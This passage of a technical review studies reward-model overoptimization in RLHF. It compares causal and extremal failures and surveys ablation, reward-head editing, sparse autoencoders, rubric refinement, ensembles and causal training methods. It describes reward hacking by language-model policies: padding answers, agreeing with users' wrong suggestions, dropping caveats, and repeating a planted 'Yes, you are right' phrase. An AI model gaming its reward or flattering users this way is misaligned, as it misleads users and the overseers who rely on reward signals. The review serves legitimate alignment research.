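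Position is the clearest causal mistake of the three, since an option's place in a list can't make it more correct. In multiple-choice math, removing the position directions cut the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. The results were less consistent elsewhere. The standard deviation fell only from 17.2 points to 16.0 for the smallest Skywork model, and the Llama-based one did not improve.

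### Sycophancy and model style

Sycophancy here means agreeing with an answer the user suggested. Fein and colleagues used questions that a reward model could answer correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models scored agreement with the wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases.

Removing the agreement direction made the reward models agree less with users who were right, and it did not reliably reduce agreement with users who were wrong. On BIG-bench, a varied set of reasoning tasks, it reduced the 8B Qwen model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions where the reward model was wrong and the user was right, it also reduced helpful agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%. In math, the AllenAI model's harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

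The reward models seem to represent agreement with a user's suggestion in much the same way whether the suggestion is good or bad evidence about the answer. A linear classifier trained to separate the two kinds of agreement reached an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

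Model style is a subtler feature. To measure it, the team compared how likely each response was under one language model with how likely it was under a panel of others, then correlated the result with the reward model's score. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in size, but some were larger. For example, scores from the smallest Skywork model had a correlation of 0.37 with resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's writing.

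Fein and colleagues classify length, uncertainty and position as "low-complexity" biases, and sycophancy and style as "high-complexity" ones that resist a linear correction. The evidence that style resists linear correction is weaker than this classification suggests. A linear classifier could detect style with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction reduced this to between 0.53 and 0.62, so most of what the classifier could detect disappeared. After removal, the AUC for length was 0.51 to 0.77, so by this measure more of length remained than of style, although style was harder to detect in the first place.

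### Why simple and complex don't match causal and extremal

Whether a bias is simple or complex may not show whether the failure is causal or extremal. Simple biases can look causal because a useless feature seems easy to delete, and complex ones can look extremal because a useful feature seems entangled with the rest of the reward model's scoring.

Examining the reward model alone cannot show whether a proxy failure is causal or extremal. The same network could serve as the reward model both in World A, where length accompanied quality without causing it, and in World B, where length improved quality up to a point. Its activations and the results of any probe or ablation would be identical in both worlds.

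Real features can also break the pattern in either direction. A reward model might represent worked steps along a single direction, and such steps could help readers until an answer has too many. This would be a simple feature with an extremal failure. A preference for one language model's phrasing may involve many directions without improving the answer, which would make it a complex feature with a causal failure. Like the effect of length in the earlier case, the effect of sycophancy varies with the prompt, because whether adopting the user's answer helps or hurts depends on whether the user is right.

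The distinction between simple and complex is still useful for repairs because it indicates whether an easy edit might work, though not whether that edit would improve the optimized policy.

### Best-of-n after an ablation

Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose one of 64 answers to each prompt, before and after they removed the reward model's length direction. A 1B Llama model wrote the answers. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In four of the five cases, the edited model's choices beat the original model's, with length-controlled win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. But the edited AllenAI model's win rate was 46.2%, significantly below 50%, even though its correlation with length had moved closer to zero.

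Math problems are a stricter test because their answers can be checked. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points. Their scores had almost no correlation with length on these problems before the edit, so the edit had little to correct.

These results link an ablation to the quality of selected answers, which a probe cannot do. But they cover only one point on the best-of-n curve, n = 64. An edit could leave accuracy at n = 64 unchanged and still delay or prevent a decline at n = 10,000.

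### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar edit against a wider range of failures. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that contains a specific flaw. For 784 of the pairs, lawyers wrote or revised answers about law, policy and compliance, and a language model then introduced a flaw such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. The hacked versions were on average only 1% longer. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

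Eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs overall. Accuracy was much lower in some categories. When the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats, one 3B model scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs.

The edit changes the reward head, which is the list of weights w that turns the final activations into a score:

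1. For each reward model, choose the three or four professional categories on which it does worst.
2. In each category, find training pairs in which the hacked response scored higher.
3. Average the change in activations from the good response to the hacked one. This gives one direction per category.
4. Remove from the weights the part that lies in the space spanned by these directions.

If P is the projection onto that space, the new weights are

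w_new = w − αPw

With a weighted-sum score, this has the same effect as subtracting the directions from the activations, so HARVE and the method of Fein and colleagues differ mainly in how they choose the directions. But HARVE also uses larger values of α, from 1.1 to 2.5 across the eight models, and values above 1 reverse the original weighting instead of just removing it. At α = 2.5, the reward model penalizes a direction one and a half times as strongly as it had rewarded it. The benefit therefore doesn't purely measure how much the original score depended on those directions.

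Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted categories, though the results for individual models in their main table average 24.0. Fine-tuning on similar examples produced much smaller gains. They also write that the other categories improved in all eight models, but the table shows declines of 0.4 to 1.9 points in three. On a separate benchmark, one model's math score fell from 36% to 29% while its chat score doubled.

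The pairs are more informative about causal failure than the edit is. Reviewers judged the hacked responses worse, so when one scores higher, the changes that made it worse also raised its score. Removing caveats from an ordinary legal answer is unlikely to take its length or structure outside the training range. A reward model that scores the version without caveats higher has probably learned that confident answers tend to be good, which would be a causal mistake. The rewriting model may have changed other things too, which would weaken this inference.

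A gain on fixed pairs shows that the edited model ranks those responses better, but it does not measure overoptimization. Optimization searches for whatever responses the edited model scores highest, and these may have flaws that no pair contains. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the edited models in RLHF or best-of-n.

### Readable features and misleading labels

A probe can find only a feature that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features without researchers specifying them in advance. It learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers then examine the texts that activate each entry to work out what it represents.

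Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model they call SARM. They trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, placed it halfway through a Llama model, and discarded the later layers. The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the layer has activations, or 65,536 for an 8B Llama, of which at most 192 are active at once. The score is then a sum that anyone can inspect:

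score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + ... + z_M w_M

Here z is how active a feature is, w is its weight, and M is the number of features. Changing one weight affects only the responses in which that feature is active, so we can see exactly how the score depends on each feature. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another relates to ethical considerations. But Zhang and colleagues call a feature "positive" if its activity correlates with human preference. We can't tell from this correlation whether adding calculations to an answer would improve it, or whether good answers in the data just happened to contain more of them.

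*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the autoencoder to finished reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. The team looked for features whose activity differed greatly between chosen and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety, and kept 32. They used these features to rank the training comparisons by how strongly they favored safe behavior, then retrained the reward model on altered data. Reversing the labels on a small number of the highest-ranked comparisons sharply reduced the model's safety score with little effect on chat, while dropping the lowest-ranked comparisons improved safety.

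This intervention on the training data shows that the features can identify comparisons that affect what the reward model learns. Shi and colleagues measured the result on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of fixed comparisons. Like HARVE's gain, it is weak evidence of what a policy would do under strong optimization.

Researchers can also mislabel features. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning attempts. A selected set of features separated the two groups cleanly, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (a measure of how distinct two clusters are, with a maximum of 1). This result could easily have led someone to mislabel them as features that detect good reasoning.

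The researchers' own controls, however, suggested that most of the apparent difference in reasoning was a difference in whether the solution was finished. Among the high-reward attempts, 99% contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others. A classifier given only an attempt's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it had a boxed answer reached an AUC of 0.70. A classifier given only the words reached 0.75 on held-out attempts. Choosing features because they separated the groups had also inflated the result, since the silhouette score across all 16,384 features was only 0.005.

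The study applied its autoencoder to an ordinary language model, so it doesn't show that the same confusion occurs in reward models. But the same problem could mislead someone diagnosing a reward model. Suppose they ablated a "reasoning" feature that actually tracked completeness, and answers got worse. This would seem to show that the reward model had relied on good reasoning, when it had relied on completeness. Finishing an answer may well improve it, but putting the result in a box may matter only to an automatic grader.

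### Hidden states and distribution shift

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared a policy's activations, or hidden states, across responses. Two responses with the same preference label had more similar states than two with different labels, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar states also tended to have closer proxy rewards.

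They attribute overoptimization to the policy moving away from the responses the reward model was trained on. To counter this, they fed the policy's current hidden states into the reward model and kept updating its scoring layer during training. For an 8B Llama policy, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.4% to 34.5%. When they replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate was only 25.4%, so the states contained information the reward model could use.

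The finding is evidence that hidden states are associated with reward, and it makes a shift during optimization easier to track. It doesn't show which mistake led to the shift, because a causal mistake can also move a policy far from the training data, as happened with the spinning robot arm.

Activations can be distinct without a large shift. HARVE's hacked legal answers have almost the same length and structure as the good ones, but their activations differ in consistent ways. To distinguish extremal from causal failure, researchers would need to identify the features that set overoptimized responses apart, then test each feature's effect on ordinary answers.

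### Removing a feature and optimizing again

A more decisive experiment would combine an ablation with Gao and colleagues' measurement. Researchers would optimize one policy against the original reward model and another against the same model with a feature removed, then plot gold reward for both from the start until well past the peak. If both curves fell equally, the feature would not be responsible for the decline.

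The early part of the curves could also help to distinguish the two readings. As an illustration, let q be the quality of an answer's content and l its added length. The reward model scores q + l, and removing the length direction leaves q. Optimization moves the policy a distance d in the direction that raises the score fastest, so q and l both reach 0.71d under the original score, while under the edited one q reaches d and l stays at 0. True reward is q − 0.3l² if length never helps, and q + l − 0.3l² if it helps up to a point:

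| Distance d | Edited score, either case | Original score, length never helps | Original score, length helps at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 6.0 | −1.2 | 3.1 |

Under causal failure, the edited reward model does better from the start. Under extremal failure, it does worse until a distance of about 2.8 and better after that, because the edit removes a real benefit along with the later harm.

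This prediction assumes that the reward model can detect quality without using length. In Worlds A and B it can't, so removing length leaves a constant score, best-of-n becomes a random draw, and true reward stays at −0.1. The loss of early gains would make World A look extremal, although its mistake is causal. The experiment would therefore still need the working test, in which people compare ordinary answers with and without the feature.

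The comparison must also be made at equal KL divergence, because an edit can change the scale of the scores. When Fein and colleagues removed the length, uncertainty and position directions from the 8B Qwen model, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 shrank from 10.7 to 5.5. With a fixed KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The policy would move less, which alone could make a decline disappear.

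Lamparth and colleagues come closest to this experiment. In the run described earlier, a length penalty shortened answers and reduced accuracy on trivia questions. They trained policies for 600 steps at three penalty strengths, including zero, and repeated each setting four times. Under the strongest penalty, the policies' average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while the AUC for separating right from wrong answers by confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

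Without the length penalty, trivia accuracy stayed at its starting level, so there was no decline to fix. Adding the penalty made accuracy fall. Subtracting points for length is also different from removing a reward model's reliance on length. The reward model in these runs, the Llama-based Skywork model, already penalized wordy correct answers in the math test. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reliance on length causes the usual rise and fall.

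Lamparth and colleagues also proved that scores on a fixed set of responses can't settle whether such an edit will help, even if the true reward of every response is known. One version of their argument uses a reward model that adds up length, confidence and quality, all normally distributed, where only quality counts as true reward. Removing length changes the average quality of the ideal policy under a KL penalty by

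−c/β

where β is the strength of the penalty and c is the covariance of length and quality among the initial policy's responses. With β = 1, quality falls by 0.5 if c is 0.5 and rises by 0.5 if c is −0.5. The benchmark and the edit are the same in both cases, and only the initial policy differs.

A calibration method by Zeyu Huang and others estimates how reward-model scores vary with answer length and subtracts the trend. Across pooled AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and on math problems the method strengthened the correlation within prompts in four of the five reward models. With the AllenAI model, the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

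Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that true reward fell in at least one setting for five of them. Another twelve had reported gains after optimization, but too few other features were tracked to rule out a shift from one bias to another. For the remaining thirteen, true reward was not measured after optimization.

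## Repairs as tests of the diagnosis

If the failure is extremal, the reward model needs better information about extreme responses. If it is causal, the reward model needs pairs that separate a feature from quality within the ordinary range, such as two equally informative answers of different lengths. A repair that moves the peak of true reward or softens the fall favors one reading only if it would have failed under the other. Most of the repairs below could work under both, so their success doesn't show that they fixed the problem they were designed for.

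### Errors at the top of the ranking

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that overoptimization comes mainly from errors among high-reward responses. They model the proxy as a distortion f of gold reward, so a response with gold reward r has proxy reward f(r). They assume that both rewards are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 across the initial policy's responses. A response's gold reward is then the fraction of the initial policy's responses that it beats, and a policy's average gold reward is its win rate against the initial policy.

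For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, they prove that this win rate is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(su) du / ∫₀¹ exp(su) du

Here u is the proxy reward, f⁻¹(u) is the gold reward of the responses that receive it, and s is one divided by the penalty strength. The KL divergence depends on s but not on f, so different proxies can be compared at the same KL divergence. The factor exp(su) makes the top of the ranking dominate. At s = 5, it is about 148 times as large for a response at the very top as for one at the very bottom.

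Zhang and colleagues computed the curves for proxies that reverse the order of the best or the worst responses. Applying their formula to proxies that reverse half of the ranking gives these win rates:

| KL divergence (nats) | Correct proxy | Bottom half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 95% | 55% |
| 3.6 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

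Reversing the bottom half soon stops making a difference, while reversing the top half produces a rise and then a fall back toward the 50% that a random draw would achieve. Zhang and colleagues also found that a proxy that ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly comes close to the ideal curve at moderate KL divergences.

Errors about poor responses are harmless in this calculation only because the proxy still ranks those responses lowest. If it gave some of them top scores, strong optimization would select them, as in the simulations by Gui and colleagues where the noise was largest for the worst responses. The errors that matter are therefore those among responses with high proxy reward, whatever their true quality.

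Knowing where the errors lie also doesn't explain why the reward model made them. In the formula, f⁻¹(u) is the average true reward at each proxy rank, so the theorem again concerns the conditional mean curve, which is identical in Worlds A and B despite their different causes. The set-up gives any two responses of equal quality the same proxy reward, so it also can't represent a reward model that prefers the padded version of an answer.

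### Rubrics refined with better answers

Zhang and colleagues then tried to reduce errors at the top in practice. Their proxy is a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 writes the list, a smaller model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-4.1 refines a rubric by identifying what distinguishes two answers and changing the criteria accordingly.

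The answers came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro) or a diverse pool of 16 leading models. With four pairs, the team compared the two highest-scoring answers under the current rubric in each round. They trained an 8B Qwen3 base model on each kind of rubric, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of a stronger version of Qwen3. For medical questions, they also used HealthBench, which grades answers with expert-written criteria.

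| Rubric | Win rate, medical | HealthBench | Accuracy, stronger answers | Accuracy, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The accuracy columns show how often each rubric matched GPT-4.1's judgment of which of two answers was better. Ties count as errors, so accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

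Longer training runs in medicine and finance come closest to an overoptimization curve. Policies trained on the unrefined rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly in win rate and benchmark score. When the rubrics were refined with four diverse pairs, the decline came much later, so the repair delayed overoptimization but did not remove it.

This is what we would expect if better information about excellent answers repairs an extremal failure, but the refinements changed several things at once. One medical rubric scored two great answers 18 out of 20. Its refinement added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of the answers met. The original rubric had left out something relevant, which Gao and colleagues would call an extremal failure. But 11.7% of all refinements in the health domain shifted a rubric's focus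 from superficial to substantive qualities, which is how one would correct a causal mistake. Refinements of this kind came from pairs of good answers about as often as from pairs of great ones.

Accuracy on stronger answers doesn't fully account for the results either. Using diverse answers raised the win rate by 3 points, while this accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a drop small enough to be chance.

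The team also trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on medical answers. Training on comparisons between the base model's answers led to a win rate of 26.8%, versus 22.4% for comparisons between Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the stronger model's answers taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to a language-model judge. If so, data from the top of the quality range can introduce a causal mistake. But they used only 5,000 comparisons of each kind, and they note that other researchers have succeeded with up to 20 million.

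### Fresh labels in rounds

Developers can also get labels on extreme responses by collecting them as training proceeds. After each round of optimization, people compare the current policy's answers and the developers train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, that α and β are the same in every round, and that the distances add up. Each round then gains

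(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

and all k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Fresh labels therefore add βd log k to the gold reward and leave the α term unchanged. The peak is then k times as far out and k times as high, because the policy can follow the original curve up to its peak k times. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round peaks at a gold reward of 1.4 at d = 2.7, and four rounds would peak at 5.4 at d = 10.9.

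Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for large k. The fitted curve is infinitely steep at its start, so at any fixed distance the predicted gold reward grows without limit as the rounds become shorter. They left it to later research to check how far their assumptions hold.

Fresh labels could repair causal failure as well as extremal failure. Gao et al. attributed β mainly to extremal failure and expected causal failure to behave like the noise in α, but they also assumed that α stays constant, and fresh labels could change it. Suppose an optimized policy now writes answers of 400 to 800 words, and people prefer the shorter ones. Extra words might help only up to 300, which would be extremal failure, or they might never have helped and readers dislike padding, which would be causal failure. The new comparisons look the same in both cases. A reward model trained on them learns to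 penalize length among such answers, so the true reward stops falling in either case.

The two readings may still differ on ordinary answers. If the developers keep the old comparisons, in which longer answers tend to win, the new reward model may still reward padding up to 300 words. Under the causal reading, this is a leftover mistake that makes the policy worse than it could be but need not cause another fall. Success with fresh labels therefore doesn't show which reading is correct.

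Ensembles raise the same difficulty. Researchers train several reward models and optimize the average or the lowest of their scores, so a policy gains less from a response that only one model overrates. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early study of ensembles, from 2023, found that they only partly mitigated reward hacking. Averaging m reward models with independent errors divides the variance of the error by m but leaves any shared error in place. If the shared training data favors long answers, all the models may learn to reward length, whether or not length helps.

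An ensemble can also help keep a policy close to the training data, because the reward models' scores tend to differ more on unfamiliar responses. This would reduce an extremal failure, but also a causal failure like that of the spinning robot arm, which moved far faster than anything in the training data.

### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

Reward-head editing changes the scores of a finished reward model. The causal repairs described here instead change what the reward model learns, and each starts from a causal graph.

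In the graph in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, an answer has causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. True reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. The training method, called Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five causal attributes.
2. It rewrites existing answers to be better or worse in one attribute at a time, and the better version counts as the winner.
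3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

The researchers used best-of-n to compare Crome with a standard reward model on 2,985 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column is calculated from the others:

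| n | Crome wins | Standard wins | Ties | Crome's share, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome wins two-thirds of the decided comparisons with the standard reward model at every n. Its lead grows from 14 points to 23 because ties become rarer as n increases, so the growing lead doesn't show that the standard model is overoptimizing and Crome isn't. Ties probably become rarer because the two reward models choose the same answer less often from a larger set. Crome did about equally well against RRM, a method that adds a similar amount of data, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain its advantage.

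In a safety test, as n rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. At n = 32, the refusal rate for harmless prompts was about 6% with both. Crome therefore prevented roughly a quarter of the increase in successful harmful prompts but did not remove the cause of the rest.

Crome could succeed even if misleading features hadn't caused the problem. The rewritten answers in step 2 teach the reward model to recognize quality, and the ties in step 3 teach it to ignore other differences. Recognizing quality better might also help it judge unusual answers, which would help with an extremal failure. When the researchers tested Crome without the ties, its accuracy on fixed comparisons was lower, but they would need a best-of-n curve to learn which step improved the selected answers.

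### Making scores independent of a feature

Wang and colleagues draw a different graph, with a direct arrow from the spurious factor to the human label. In this graph, the people who compare answers are themselves biased, so their judgments can't serve as the true reward.

When training the reward model, Wang and colleagues group responses by the chosen factor, such as length, and penalize differences in the distribution of scores between groups. One version applies the penalty to all responses together, while a conditional version applies it separately to preferred and rejected responses.

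Their clearest result comes from a phrase planted in the training data. "Yes, you are right" began 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. After PPO, the researchers drew 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The share was 93% with a standard reward model, 63% with the general penalty and 20% with the conditional one. The user's suggested answer was correct in all of these prompts, so the phrase was true but added nothing to the solution. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a known feature after optimization, but it doesn't measure how true reward changes during training.

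Suppressing a feature doesn't always improve the policy. In a test on film reviews, Wang and colleagues linked positive reviews to mentions of music in the training data. The conditional penalty cut the resulting bias from 13.5 to 2.9 on their scale, but accuracy on reviews that mention music fell from 74% to 56%. The general penalty reduced the bias only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both penalties greatly improved accuracy.

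This kind of penalty can also make a correct reward model worse. In World A, longer answers tend to be more informative. If a reward model scored only informativeness, padding an answer would not change its score, but scores would still rise with length across natural answers. Making the scores independent of length would therefore make them a less accurate measure of informativeness. The conditional version reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since longer answers can be more informative even among the preferred ones.

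### Splitting the reward model's representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, which doesn't require anyone to name the spurious features. It converts the reward model's final activations into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512, and computes the score from the causal part alone. A second output layer is trained to predict human preferences from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail. Another layer is trained to reconstruct the original activations from both parts, which discourages the network from discarding information.

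This study comes closer than the other two to measuring the effect of a causal repair on the curve, because its math problems have answers that a program can check. As PPO continued, accuracy declined to varying degrees under three other reward models while their scores remained high. Under CausalRM, accuracy and score moved together. The final accuracies on three sets of problems were:

| Problems | Before PPO | Standard reward model | CausalRM |
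|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.4% | 85.5% | 91.8% |
| MATH | 53.3% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| GSM-Hard | 54.5% | 50.3% | 71.0% |

On two of the three sets, training with the standard reward model left the policy worse than it started. Training with CausalRM did not, which is good evidence that CausalRM repaired something important.

It is less clear what CausalRM repaired. When the researchers changed only the final boxed answer in some solutions from right to wrong, CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard reward model. CausalRM's scores also varied less with length than those of a version without the split. CausalRM was thus both more sensitive to correctness and less sensitive to length, and either change could have improved the policy. The researchers removed parts of the method one by one, but they measured the effects on the reward model, not on the policy's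 accuracy during PPO.

The largest decline occurred with InfoRM, a method that compresses the activations without splitting them. Average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH fell from 67% to 48%, and length had little to do with it. The policy had often stopped writing a boxed final answer, so the program had nothing to check. Some of the decline may therefore be due to formatting.

### Who decided what was spurious

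In Crome, a language model lists the attributes that matter, and all others count as spurious by default. Wang and colleagues choose the spurious factor themselves. For a feature such as length, both approaches rely on an assumption about what the working test would measure. If length helps up to a point, these methods reduce the early rise in true reward, just as ablating length does.

Crome's ties are a partial exception. They train the reward model to treat two answers to the wrong question as equally bad, regardless of length or formatting. This label is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether length improves a relevant answer. A reward model could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

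CausalRM uses the preference data to separate causal from non-causal factors, which creates another problem. If long answers win more often, length helps predict preferences. The method removes predictive information from the non-causal part, so it could push length into the causal part, where it affects the score. The researchers prove that the causal factors are recoverable in principle, up to a reversible transformation. But the proof requires data from several environments that differ only in their spurious factors, and the training method doesn't use separate environments. They acknowledge that recovering true causes from preference data alone remains an open problem in general.

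### A four-cell experiment

A better test would cross the two repairs, so that each could succeed or fail separately. It might run as follows for length:

1. Train four reward models on the same base set of comparisons, and record the range of lengths in it.
2. Give each reward model the same number of additional comparisons, for example 20,000, from a different source.
   - **Neither repair:** more comparisons between natural answers of ordinary length.
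   - **Ordinary-range pairs:** longer and shorter versions of the same answer, both rewritten and both of ordinary length.
   - **Extreme-range labels:** comparisons between answers longer than almost any in the base set.
   - **Both repairs:** 10,000 of each special kind.
3. Have the same gold judge label everything. Nobody should label a pair a tie because they believe that length is irrelevant.
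4. Optimize identical policies against the four reward models, repeat with different random seeds, and plot gold reward against KL divergence until well past the peak.

The equal budgets matter because extra comparisons of any kind may help. Halving each special set in the last cell should lower gold reward only slightly if it grows as slowly with data as Aouad and colleagues found.

A constructed example shows what to expect. Let q be the quality of an answer's content and l its added length, with ordinary answers running up to l = 1. The original reward model scores q + l. Beyond l = 1, each unit of length lowers true reward by 2 under both readings. Up to l = 1, a unit of length adds nothing under the causal reading and adds 1 under the extremal reading. Optimization moves the policy a distance d in the direction that raises the score fastest. Assume that each set of labels teaches the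 reward model the correct effect of length in the range it covers, and that the reward model otherwise keeps what it had learned. True reward at d = 1, 2 and 4 is then:

| Added labels | Causal reading | Extremal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7, 0.6, −0.8 | 1.4, 1.6, 0.2 |
| Ordinary-range pairs | 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 | 1.4, 1.6, 0.2 |
| Extreme-range labels | 0.7, 1.6, 3.6 | 1.4, 2.6, 4.6 |
| Both | 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 | 1.4, 2.6, 4.6 |

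Without a repair, both curves peak at the same distance, about 1.4. Labels from the extreme range remove the decline after the peak whether the failure is extremal or causal, because the policy stops adding length at l = 1. Success with fresh labels, or with better data about extreme responses, therefore can't show which kind of failure occurred.

The ordinary-range pairs can distinguish the two diagnoses. If the failure is causal, training on these pairs stops the reward model from rewarding length, so the policy never starts to pad. True reward improves from the beginning and the fall disappears, even though the reward model has seen no extreme answers. If the failure is extremal, the pairs confirm that length is useful in the ordinary range, and the curve doesn't change. The last cell, which adds extreme-range labels to the ordinary-range pairs, provides a check. The added labels should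 bring little further gain if the failure is causal and a large one if it is extremal.

Real results would probably be less clear-cut. If length is partly useful and partly a stand-in for informativeness, ordinary-range pairs should raise the early part of the curve and delay the fall, and extreme-range labels should delay it further. If none of the special labels does better than the same number of natural comparisons, length is probably not responsible, and the cause might be another feature or too little data of every kind.

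The experiment could also mislead in two ways. As with an ablation, a reward model that needs length as a clue to quality may judge poorly without it, and a causal failure would then look like one that ordinary-range pairs can't repair. A policy that no longer gains from length may also exploit something else, such as a confident tone, as in the runs by Lamparth and colleagues. The researchers would need to measure other features of the answers throughout training and repeat the experiment for any that started to increase.
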